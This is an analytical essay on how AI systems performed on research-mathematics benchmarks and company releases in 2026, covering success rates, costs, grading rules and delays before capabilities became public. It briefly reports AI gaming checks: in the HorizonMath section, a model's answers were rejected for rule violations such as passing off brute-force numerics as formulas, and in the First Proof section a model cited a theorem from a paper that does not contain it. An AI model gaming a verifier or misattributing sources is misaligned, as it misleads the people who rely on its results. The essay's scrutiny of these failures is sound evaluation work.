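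The requirement to use Lean probably also favors short proofs. A self-contained argument takes relatively little work to write in Lean, but one that relies on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library can take far more. The 18-page unit distance proof relies on such a theorem, and its Lean version is 1.2 million lines long. A model would have to write almost five lines a second without a break to produce it in 72 hours. The unit distance proof is the most celebrated AI solution of an Erdős problem, yet it would almost certainly have counted as a failure in this test.

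A low score can therefore considerably understate mathematical ability. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. A test like this one would have given no credit for the rest. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians often treat such a result as final until someone solves that problem.

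The burden of formalizing proofs is getting lighter. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level tasks in formalizing known mathematics in Lean. In one task, the published proof led to a dead end and the model found a different route. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 48 each. This progress helps anyone who has to check proofs, but it makes FrontierMath Erdős harder to interpret. If one of these models scores 10 percent, some of the gain over GPT-6 Astra may come from ideas that the older model also produced but could not formalize in time.

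### From five solved conjectures to seventeen

On the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI lists every conjecture that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October 2026 there were 17. Epoch AI labels each solution as a benchmark run, another of its own attempts, or the work of outsiders, and only the benchmark runs count towards a score.

| Source of the solution | Conditions | Conjectures solved |
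|---|---|---|
| First benchmark run | One attempt each, $300 and 72 hours | 2 |
| Epoch AI's other attempts up to September | Larger budgets, several attempts | 3 more |
| Everything since then, including OpenAI's October release | Mostly undisclosed | 12 more |

The 3 percent is one model's success rate per attempt, while the 25 percent is the share of the listed problems that everybody together had solved by a certain date. It would therefore be wrong to say that AI's success rate rose from 3 to 25 percent in two months.

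The twelve new solutions nevertheless change how one should read the first scores. In its announcement on 1 September, Epoch AI called AI breakthroughs on problems like these "real but still fairly uncommon", at least for a model that has to use Lean and can spend only $300. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported results from an unreleased model. The 3 percent score accurately measured GPT-6 Astra's performance under tight limits, but it was far too low as an estimate of what a leading company could do with a stronger model.

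On 1 September, 63 of the conjectures were still open, and twelve of them were resolved over the next eight weeks. That is twelve resolutions in about ten problem-years, or 1.2 per problem-year, which would imply a half-life of about seven months. For the whole Erdős website, the rate over the previous year had been about 25 percent a year, on problems that were easier on average. Many of the twelve resolutions came from a single release, so there is no steady rate to project forward. The same model may also have tried many of the other 51 conjectures without success.

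The count was still 17 in late November, although Epoch AI updates it by hand and may have missed some solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a running list of the group's posts, had no further announcement about the benchmark by then, so models released in the autumn, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had no announced scores.

### Dropping the problems that are already solved

Published solutions may contaminate future tests, but they did not contaminate the existing scores. As of 29 October, the latest published training cutoff of any model tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to drop every conjecture solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

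For a future model whose training data ends on 1 November 2026, the repair removes at least 17 conjectures and leaves at most 51. If 51 remain and the model resolves three, it scores 6 percent. The comparison with older models is fair, since none of the models could have read a solution. But the repair also removes problems 74 and 126, the only two that GPT-6 Astra solved, so Astra's score falls to zero, the same as the four models it had beaten.

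This will happen every time, because the rule removes the problems that AI has solved. Older models' scores fall towards zero, and each new model is tested on the harder problems that remain. A model could be clearly better than GPT-6 Astra and still resolve none of the 51. If successive models all scored around 3 percent on successively shorter lists, a chart of their scores would be flat even though AI was improving quickly. A better record of progress would keep each model's original score, with the date and the list of conjectures still open at the time.

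Epoch AI points out that failures on the dropped conjectures remain informative. If a later model can't prove a conjecture that an earlier model proved, even though it may have read the solution, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics.

The repair also depends on the cutoff dates that companies publish, and it removes solutions but not the methods behind them. A model trained on a new proof about one Sidon problem may be able to adapt the idea to another that is still open. Mathematicians often do this, and it would be odd to call it cheating, but it means that a later model's higher score would partly reflect what earlier systems had discovered.

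## Lists built to test AI: First Proof, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems

Unlike FrontierMath Erdős, three other lists built to test AI do not require proofs in Lean. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, collects problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so experts can grade proofs written in ordinary prose. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems consist mostly or entirely of unsolved problems, and include only problems whose answers a computer program can check.

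Somebody has already solved each problem in First Proof, so a correct answer does not resolve an open problem. But the AI has to find a proof that it could not have read, which is much of what makes an open problem hard.

### First Proof's trial round in February 2026

For the informal first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Each answer had a proof of at most five pages. Anyone could spend a week on the questions with any AI system. The organizers did not grade the results or check how much people had helped the AI.

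OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. The company had also believed its proof of problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The score of five out of ten differs from the success rates in earlier sections, partly because it combines results from several versions of the model. The model was still in training that week, and it solved two problems at first and the others as training went on. OpenAI's staff also sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation.

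### The second round: 39 submissions and thirty referees

In the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every test themselves and accepted only systems that used publicly available models. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. The problems' contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, and most had recorded in advance how hard they thought their problem was.

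One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering problem 6, which left 39 submissions in total. Two or three referees graded each submission without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct proof passed even if its citations were terrible.

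| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but no system passed all seven. Of the 39 submissions, 17 (44 percent) passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven", presumably because the organizers thought ProofCouncil might well have solved problem 6. Momus's score is probably too low, because its team found signs that software faults had corrupted the run.

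The harnesses helped less than you would expect from their cost. Moonshot used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on the same model, solved two more, problems 3 and 5. Its proof of problem 5 differed from the contributors' proof and impressed the referees.

The ten problems were probably harder for AI than a random sample of similar research questions. Before choosing them, the organizers let the contributors try candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of those models solved any of the ten.

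### How well human effort predicted AI success

People had already solved the problems, so we can compare how long they took with how well the AI systems did. The contributors gave usable times for six of the ten problems.

| Problem | Time people needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
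| 10 (operator algebras) | 2 to 3 weeks, for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random processes) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The problem people solved fastest was also the easiest for AI, but otherwise there is little pattern. Two systems wrote essentially flawless proofs for problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians months, and none made substantial progress on problem 4. These results suggest that knowing how hard a problem was for people, which is supposed to be a strength of First Proof, helps only a little in predicting whether AI will solve it. But six problems are too few to show that human time is useless as a guide.

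Resemblance to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz of Brown University spent about four years, on and off, proving that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and published the proof in 2025. For problem 2 he restated the question in terms of maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that no system could just cite his theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting, and two of them reused his labels for points without citing the paper. The solution to problem 2 had not leaked, but most of the method was public. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best when a problem was similar in structure to results already in the literature.

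Human referees could also give credit that a program could not. Problem 3 concerns a set of coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors could prove this only when p is at most 10^−46, though they suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil did not prove the claim for that whole range, but it did so for some values, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and showed that the claim fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. All three referees judged the work correct and new, and recommended minor revisions.

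The referees also had to catch false proofs that looked convincing. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper doesn't contain it.

### Nine out of ten in October

By October the same test was nearly too easy. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of ten new problems correctly for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

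First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists three other systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports their scores. MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, got four right. Siege, a system from Anthropic, got three right and declined to submit answers to five, in the first round to penalize wrong answers. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and got none right.

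First Proof concludes that the leading systems improved, since OpenAI's model rose from five correct answers to seven. That increase alone is weak evidence, because if both models had a 60 percent chance of solving each problem, the newer one would still lead by two or more about a quarter of the time. The problems were also different, and the limit on the length of the human proofs had risen from eight pages to twelve. The cost of OpenAI's model fell from $23 per correct answer to about $5 in four months, which is more convincing evidence.

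GPT-6 Astra's results here are very different from its results on FrontierMath Erdős, where it resolved two of 68 conjectures at about $10,000 each. Lean and the fame of the Erdős problems each explain some of the gap. First Proof also guarantees that every problem has a fairly short proof, while an Erdős problem may have none that anybody could find. In September, the model could already prove most of the smaller results that mathematicians need in the course of their work, but a forecaster who watched only the famous conjectures would have thought AI was far from useful for proofs.

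### Hard to find, easy to check

HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems avoid referees by asking for an object instead of a proof. One example is a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. This one has four rows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

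Until August 2026, nobody had found a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, a number with more than 134,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. But a proposed grid has only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare, which an ordinary computer can do very quickly. The people who build these tests call this difference in difficulty a generator-verifier gap.

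As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, a problem that asks for a mathematical object is impossible to solve if the object doesn't exist. HorizonMath, for example, asks for three 10 × 10 grids of digits that combine in a particular way, and nobody knows whether such grids exist. A program can check whether proposed grids work, but it can't confirm that none exist.

### HorizonMath and the answers that broke the rules

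*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, which has grown from 101 problems to 113. Ten are calibration problems with known answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were calibration problems, so it solved six of the 103 open ones, or 6 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of those six.

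Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that people can so far only calculate approximately. One comes from a 2024 physics paper that expressed a constant, about 1.77425, as a complicated integral. GPT-5.4 Pro found that it equals

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The checker compares such a formula with the number's known digits, usually the first 20. In this case, 140 digits agree.

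Agreement to 20 digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is not a proof. The bigger risk is that a model calculates the number by brute force and presents the result as a formula. The rules forbid this, and a second AI model checks for violations. It rejected 43 answers from GPT-5.4 Pro that had matched the digits. Without this check, GPT-5.4 Pro would have been credited with about 50 answers instead of eight. The score depends heavily on a language model's judgment, which Wang and colleagues admit is imperfect, but domain experts verified all six new results.

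The six results are probably less impressive than solutions to problems that people had worked on for years. AI agents compiled the first version of the list by searching the literature, and human experts then narrowed it down, but an author who leaves an integral without a formula may not have tried hard to find one. Wang and colleagues also rated the difficulty of the unsolved problems from 1 to 3, and no model solved any at level 3.

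### FrontierMath: Open Problems and its changing list

FrontierMath: Open Problems sets a higher standard for importance. Epoch AI built it partly to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's successes. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board that includes Bloom reviewed them. Even the lowest of its four tiers requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that two independent teams have worked on it.

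AI solved few of the problems at first. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and congratulated Barreto and Price, who produced the solution to Erdős problem 728. The official count was still at most one on 1 May, when a Metaculus forecasting question about it came due. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which three people had found using Claude. By mid-September it had also labeled several problems as solved by "human + AI".

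That label was new. Previously, Epoch AI counted a solution as AI's only if AI had worked alone, and credited humans with every other solution. In August, for example, it credited people with solving a famous problem about the symmetries of polynomials, although one of them said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI now suggests counting "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A rule change can therefore suddenly increase the number of AI solutions.

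On 31 July, Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems and removed two because their checking programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singular points, such as sharp tips, and the other was to find a method for deciding whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once. By mid-September, Epoch AI had removed another problem because it was no longer confident that any solution would be small enough to check.

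Other removals are more of a problem for forecasting. On the same day in July, Epoch AI dropped the Brian and Larson problem because it no longer considered the problem notable enough. In March it had dropped another problem, for which an AI had produced a solution, because no solution would be worth publishing. Each decision may have been right, but together they remove AI's easiest successes, so a rate calculated from the current list will be too low.

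Some of the remaining problems may have no solution that a program could accept. Epoch AI puts their share at "very likely at least 10%" and probably below 40 percent, which is 5 to 20 of the 50. If AI solved ten, that would be 20 percent of the list but 22 to 33 percent of the solvable problems. The unsolvable ones would then make up 13 to 50 percent of the 40 left, so progress on the list would slow even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

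### Which list is most useful for forecasting

The three designs have different strengths.

| | First Proof | HorizonMath | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well we know the difficulty | People have solved every problem, and often say how long it took | The test's makers guessed | Experts rated importance, and earlier attempts had failed |
| Risk of leaked solutions | Low until each round ends, though similar proofs may be public | Low until solutions appear | Low until solutions appear |
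| Cost of testing another model | About thirty referees | Very low, since the checkers are public | Low for Epoch AI, but outsiders must buy access to the checkers |
| Mathematics covered | Short proofs in many fields | Formulas and constructions | Constructions and algorithms, mostly in combinatorics and number theory |
| When the problems are used up | After one round | As people or AI solve them | As people or AI solve them |

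HorizonMath gives the clearest comparison between models because they all face the same problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every previously unsolved problem that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved, plus three more. This is better evidence of progress than a change between two rounds of First Proof, which use different problems. First Proof could easily make its rounds more comparable by also giving each new set of problems to an older model. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still solved five of the October problems, the two rounds would look about equally hard.

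FrontierMath: Open Problems should allow a similar comparison, because Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem. But its website stopped showing failed attempts in June, and Epoch AI does not publish a percentage score for each model. OpenAI, the only company to have bought access to the checkers as of July, can also test its models privately. The public therefore mainly sees a growing number of solutions, without the number of attempts made.

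First Proof covers the widest range of mathematics and comes closest to a mathematician's ordinary work. It still leaves out finding good conjectures and definitions, which Abouzaid and colleagues consider at least as important as proving things but have no concrete proposal for testing. The other two lists are narrower because their checkers can't assess a new theory or a proof that something is impossible. Epoch AI warns that AI may be unusually good at problems with checkable answers. The number of problems solved on those two lists could therefore rise rapidly well before AI makes similar progress in the rest of mathematics.

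First Proof may be the first of the three to stop being informative. ProofCouncil scored nine out of ten in October, so if the next round, due in January 2027, is similarly difficult, it will leave almost no room to measure improvement. The organizers can choose harder problems, but then five out of ten in January might represent more ability than nine out of ten in October.

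## OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases of August to November 2026

In its second round, First Proof accepted only systems that used publicly available models. For most of the famous AI results of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, or their employees chose the problems, ran models that were often unreleased, and decided what to publish. For most of these releases, the public doesn't know how many problems the AI tried.

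| Date | Results | Problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | OpenAI: ten results | More than ten |
| 8 September | OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes problem | Six Millennium Prize problems and a few others |
| 21 September | OpenAI: more than 100 open problems resolved | Unknown |
| 6 October | OpenAI: results on 372 problems | About 4,000 |
| 20 November | Alpöge, with Anthropic's models: the generalized Riemann hypothesis | Unknown |
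| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI: VP is not equal to VNP | Unknown |

### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. One is Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about how large a convex shape can be if its center of mass is the only grid point inside it. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5. An internal version of the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra found the answer in every dimension. OpenAI's staff used the same model to write up the ten arguments, and the model then formalized each one in Lean.

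OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total, which would be $200 per problem, although Willison (2026) read it as just under $2,000 each. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. What OpenAI published is consistent with a success rate of 50 percent (ten of 20 problems) or 2 percent (ten of 500).

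### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 28 August OpenAI began training a stronger model. Four days later its staff heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the model solved one of them by 5 September. The rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related but easier problem.

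The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers use them for aircraft, and forecasters use them for weather. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, tends to smooth the motion. Without viscosity, the equations become the simpler Euler equations. According to Quanta Magazine, many mathematicians believed that the Euler equations could allow this unlimited growth in speed, but ten years ago hardly anyone believed that the Navier–Stokes equations could.

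The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down too. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even as the speed becomes infinite. This is difficult to achieve because the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity must all become enormous and still cancel almost perfectly for the outside force to remain smooth. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, the equations stop describing real fluids at that point.

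The model solved one of the six Millennium problems it attempted, mathematicians having settled the seventh long before. But the six did not get equal effort. Nearly 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents there from the other Millennium problems. It gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The five failures are therefore weak evidence of what the model could have done on those problems with the same effort.

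### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. This time it also put statistics about the attempts in its public repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and Leech and colleagues both give the number of problems tried as about 4,000. That gives

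resolution rate per problem attempted = 372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3 percent.

The true rate could differ slightly because 4,000 is a round number. It would be 9.8 percent with 3,800 problems and 8.9 percent with 4,200. Because the list is so long, the standard error is only about half a percentage point, compared with two points for GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Erdős.

The definition of success matters far more. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only the full solutions would usually count as resolving a problem.

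| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | 19 to 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

The last row is a range because it depends on how many of the Lean proofs belong to full solutions. If full and partial results were equally likely to have a Lean proof, the number would be about 98, or 2.5 percent. The release has nearly two papers per problem, so it would be a mistake to divide the 722 papers by 4,000 and get 18 percent.

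### Withdrawals, repairs and dependent results

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. In four days, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired 17 papers, or 2.4 percent of the release.

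People will probably find more mistakes, mostly in the results without Lean proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. About 216 of the 372 results lacked a complete Lean proof in October. If a quarter of those turned out to be wrong, the overall rate would fall from 9.3 to about 8 percent, a smaller change than the one from excluding partial solutions.

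A Lean proof can still answer the wrong question, as many of Aletheia's prose answers did. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is probably lower than it was for obscure Erdős problems, because famous conjectures have settled wordings. In Lean, the statement of the release's main theorem about prime numbers is only nine lines long and uses the definition already in Lean's library, which leaves few places for a mistake.

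The 372 results also depend on one another. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. Four papers cite the theorem about primes. One mistake can therefore remove several entries from the count, as the sign error did, and one new idea can add several.

### Three hours of computing per result

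According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. By these estimates, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports from OpenAI's account that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

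The price per result leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as it did for AlphaProof Nexus. If all 4,000 attempts cost as much as an average success, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. GPT-6 Astra's $10,000 per resolution on Bloom's list of hard Erdős problems is inside that range. The true cost of the 4,000 attempts may well be higher, since an AI system often works longer on a problem it can't solve.

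At least one of the 372 results, which may be the most important, did not come from the standard procedure. The model proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, a result now called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues suspect that this took far more than three hours of computing. Excluding it hardly changes the rate, but anyone who judges a three-hour attempt by the best result in the release will expect too much of it.

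OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. For the other 362, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how little help the model received.

Of the 372 results in the release, only 78 (21 percent) are counterexamples, and most of the others are proofs of general statements. The release therefore covers more than objects that are hard to find and easy to check, which FrontierMath: Open Problems is limited to.

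### Why an earlier announcement implied 45 percent

Leech and colleagues point out that 9 percent is far below the 45 percent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 45 percent figure probably comes from a chart that OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes solution. A Chinese news report, Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), put the new model's best score on that chart at nearly 48 percent, about three times GPT-6 Astra's best.

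Taken at face value, the success rate fell by about four fifths in a month. Yet the model was still in training on 8 September, and OpenAI wrote that it was still improving. The likelier explanation is that the problems changed. The chart covered a selected set of open problems, and the October figure covers about 4,000. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 were like those on the chart, and that the model solved 48 percent of them and 5 percent of the rest:

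0.48 × 400 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 192 + 180 = 372.

The same model would then score 48 percent on one set and 9.3 percent on the other. This split is hypothetical, but GPT-6 Astra's actual scores vary even more. It scored about 16 percent on the chart, 3 percent on FrontierMath Erdős and 70 percent on the October round of First Proof.

The amount of computing and the grading may also have differed. The 48 percent was the best score on the chart and may have used more computing than an average October attempt. The October count also includes partial solutions.

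The chart's comparison between the two models is more useful because both attempted the same problems. A threefold increase from GPT-6 Astra to its successor is evidence of real progress.

### Ninety problems from the ProofAtlas list

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), an outside list of important problems, offers another way to judge the release. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers compare the importance of two problems at a time, based on how significant a solution would be, how central the problem is to its field, how famous it is and whether it has practical uses. A statistical model combines these comparisons into a ranking of 1,273 problems, giving slightly less weight to those by the Chinese models, and the site lists the top 500.

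Number theory is the largest subject, with 117 problems, followed by geometry and topology with 73. Combinatorics, which dominates many of the lists that AI has done well on, has only 34. ProofAtlas states that the ranking is not an expert consensus. It has dated notes on the current status of only 148 of the 500 problems.

Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs in OpenAI's release for 90 of the top 500 problems, or 18 percent. That is about twice the rate for all 4,000 problems. If all 500 were among those 4,000, the model got results on only 8 percent of the other 3,500.

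The most important problems are probably not the easiest, but OpenAI may have spent more on them, as it did on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A famous problem also has a large literature that a model can build on. And language models may rank a problem highly because their training data contains a lot about it, in which case the ranking partly measures how well prepared a model is to solve it.

The list also changes between editions. ProofAtlas keeps resolved problems from earlier editions on a separate record, with their old ranks. In the edition dated 6 October, the day of the release, only six of the 500 problems are labelled "resolution claim under review", so most of the 90 probably come from an earlier edition. Anyone tracking progress with the list will have to save a copy first, because each edition consists almost entirely of unsolved problems, however good AI gets.

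### The Riemann hypothesis and the permanent

A number near x has roughly a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, and adding up these chances predicts the number of primes below n. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this prediction is never off by much more than √n. For n = 10^40, the error would be at most about 10^20, while the number of primes is about 10^38. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI proved in October, implies a weaker limit of about n^(7/8), or 10^35 for the same n. Both limits ignore smaller factors.

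Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the October result an intermediate step that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On 20 November, 45 days after that step became public, Alpöge announced that he had used models from a rival company, Anthropic, to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis and covers a larger family of functions. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines, more than fourteen times as many as the one for the unit distance disproof. At dinner the evening before the announcement, somebody had asked Aaronson whether the Riemann hypothesis would take AI several more years, and he had answered that you couldn't be sure of such things anymore.

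VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, followed three days later. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger grid, both combine one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. A 20 × 20 grid has more than 2 × 10^18 such products. A shortcut computes the determinant of an n × n grid in about n³ steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

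Anthropic published a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published another later the same day. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, the proofs give different lower limits on the number of steps:

Anthropic: e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3)), OpenAI: e^(c × (ln n)^(5/4)),

where c is some positive constant, not necessarily the same in both. A fixed power n^k equals e^(k × ln n), so both limits eventually exceed it, whatever k is. Anthropic's limit grows faster and is therefore the stronger result. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than either, so the true minimum may still be much higher.

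AI had worked on the permanent in two earlier releases. In August, Astra proved that formulas for it, which are calculations that can't reuse intermediate results, need at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations. In October, its successor proved that rewriting the permanent as the determinant of a larger grid takes at least on the order of n³ rows, where the previous lower limit was n². November's proofs raised that limit above every power of n. A count of results gives all of these about the same weight, although only November's proofs settled Valiant's conjecture. Someone who tracked the permanent instead of the total number of results would have seen much faster progress.

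### How long capabilities stayed hidden

The companies knew about these results before anyone else did, and for some of them we can estimate how long before from the dates in the folder names of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Fourteen of the manuscripts listed in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) have dates from 23 September to 5 October, with a median of 12 days before the release.

| Public sign | Delay | Basis for the estimate |
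|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof | 3 days | Proof on 5 September, announcement on 8 September |
| Publication of a typical October result | About 12 days, at most 39 | Manuscript dates, and the start of training on 28 August |
| Public release of GPT-6 Astra | At least 33 days | Ten results on 1 August, system card on 3 September |
| Public release of the model behind the October results | More than 31 days | Proof on 5 September, model still unreleased on 6 October |

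The 12-day figure is probably an underestimate. A manuscript may be dated when the model wrote the paper rather than when it found the proof, and revisions can change the date. The manuscript on equations with solutions in fractions, for example, has copies dated 24 September and 6 October. OpenAI had also announced more than 100 resolutions by 21 September, so more than 100 were at least 15 days old at the time of the release.

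The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying users over the following days, so most people waited slightly longer than 33 days.

A delay of a few weeks mattered a great deal in the autumn of 2026, though it would not matter for conjectures with a half-life of a century. When Epoch AI published GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent score on 1 September, OpenAI was already training its successor, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem four days later.

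These delays are measured from a result to its publication, but models may have been able to get the result earlier. After the August release, Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, and its argument was essentially the same as Astra's only for Ehrhart's conjecture. Other people got Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a sixth, on the existence of non-sofic groups, in an ordinary chat. So models that people could already use were able to solve at least six of the ten, and apparently nobody had asked them in the right way.

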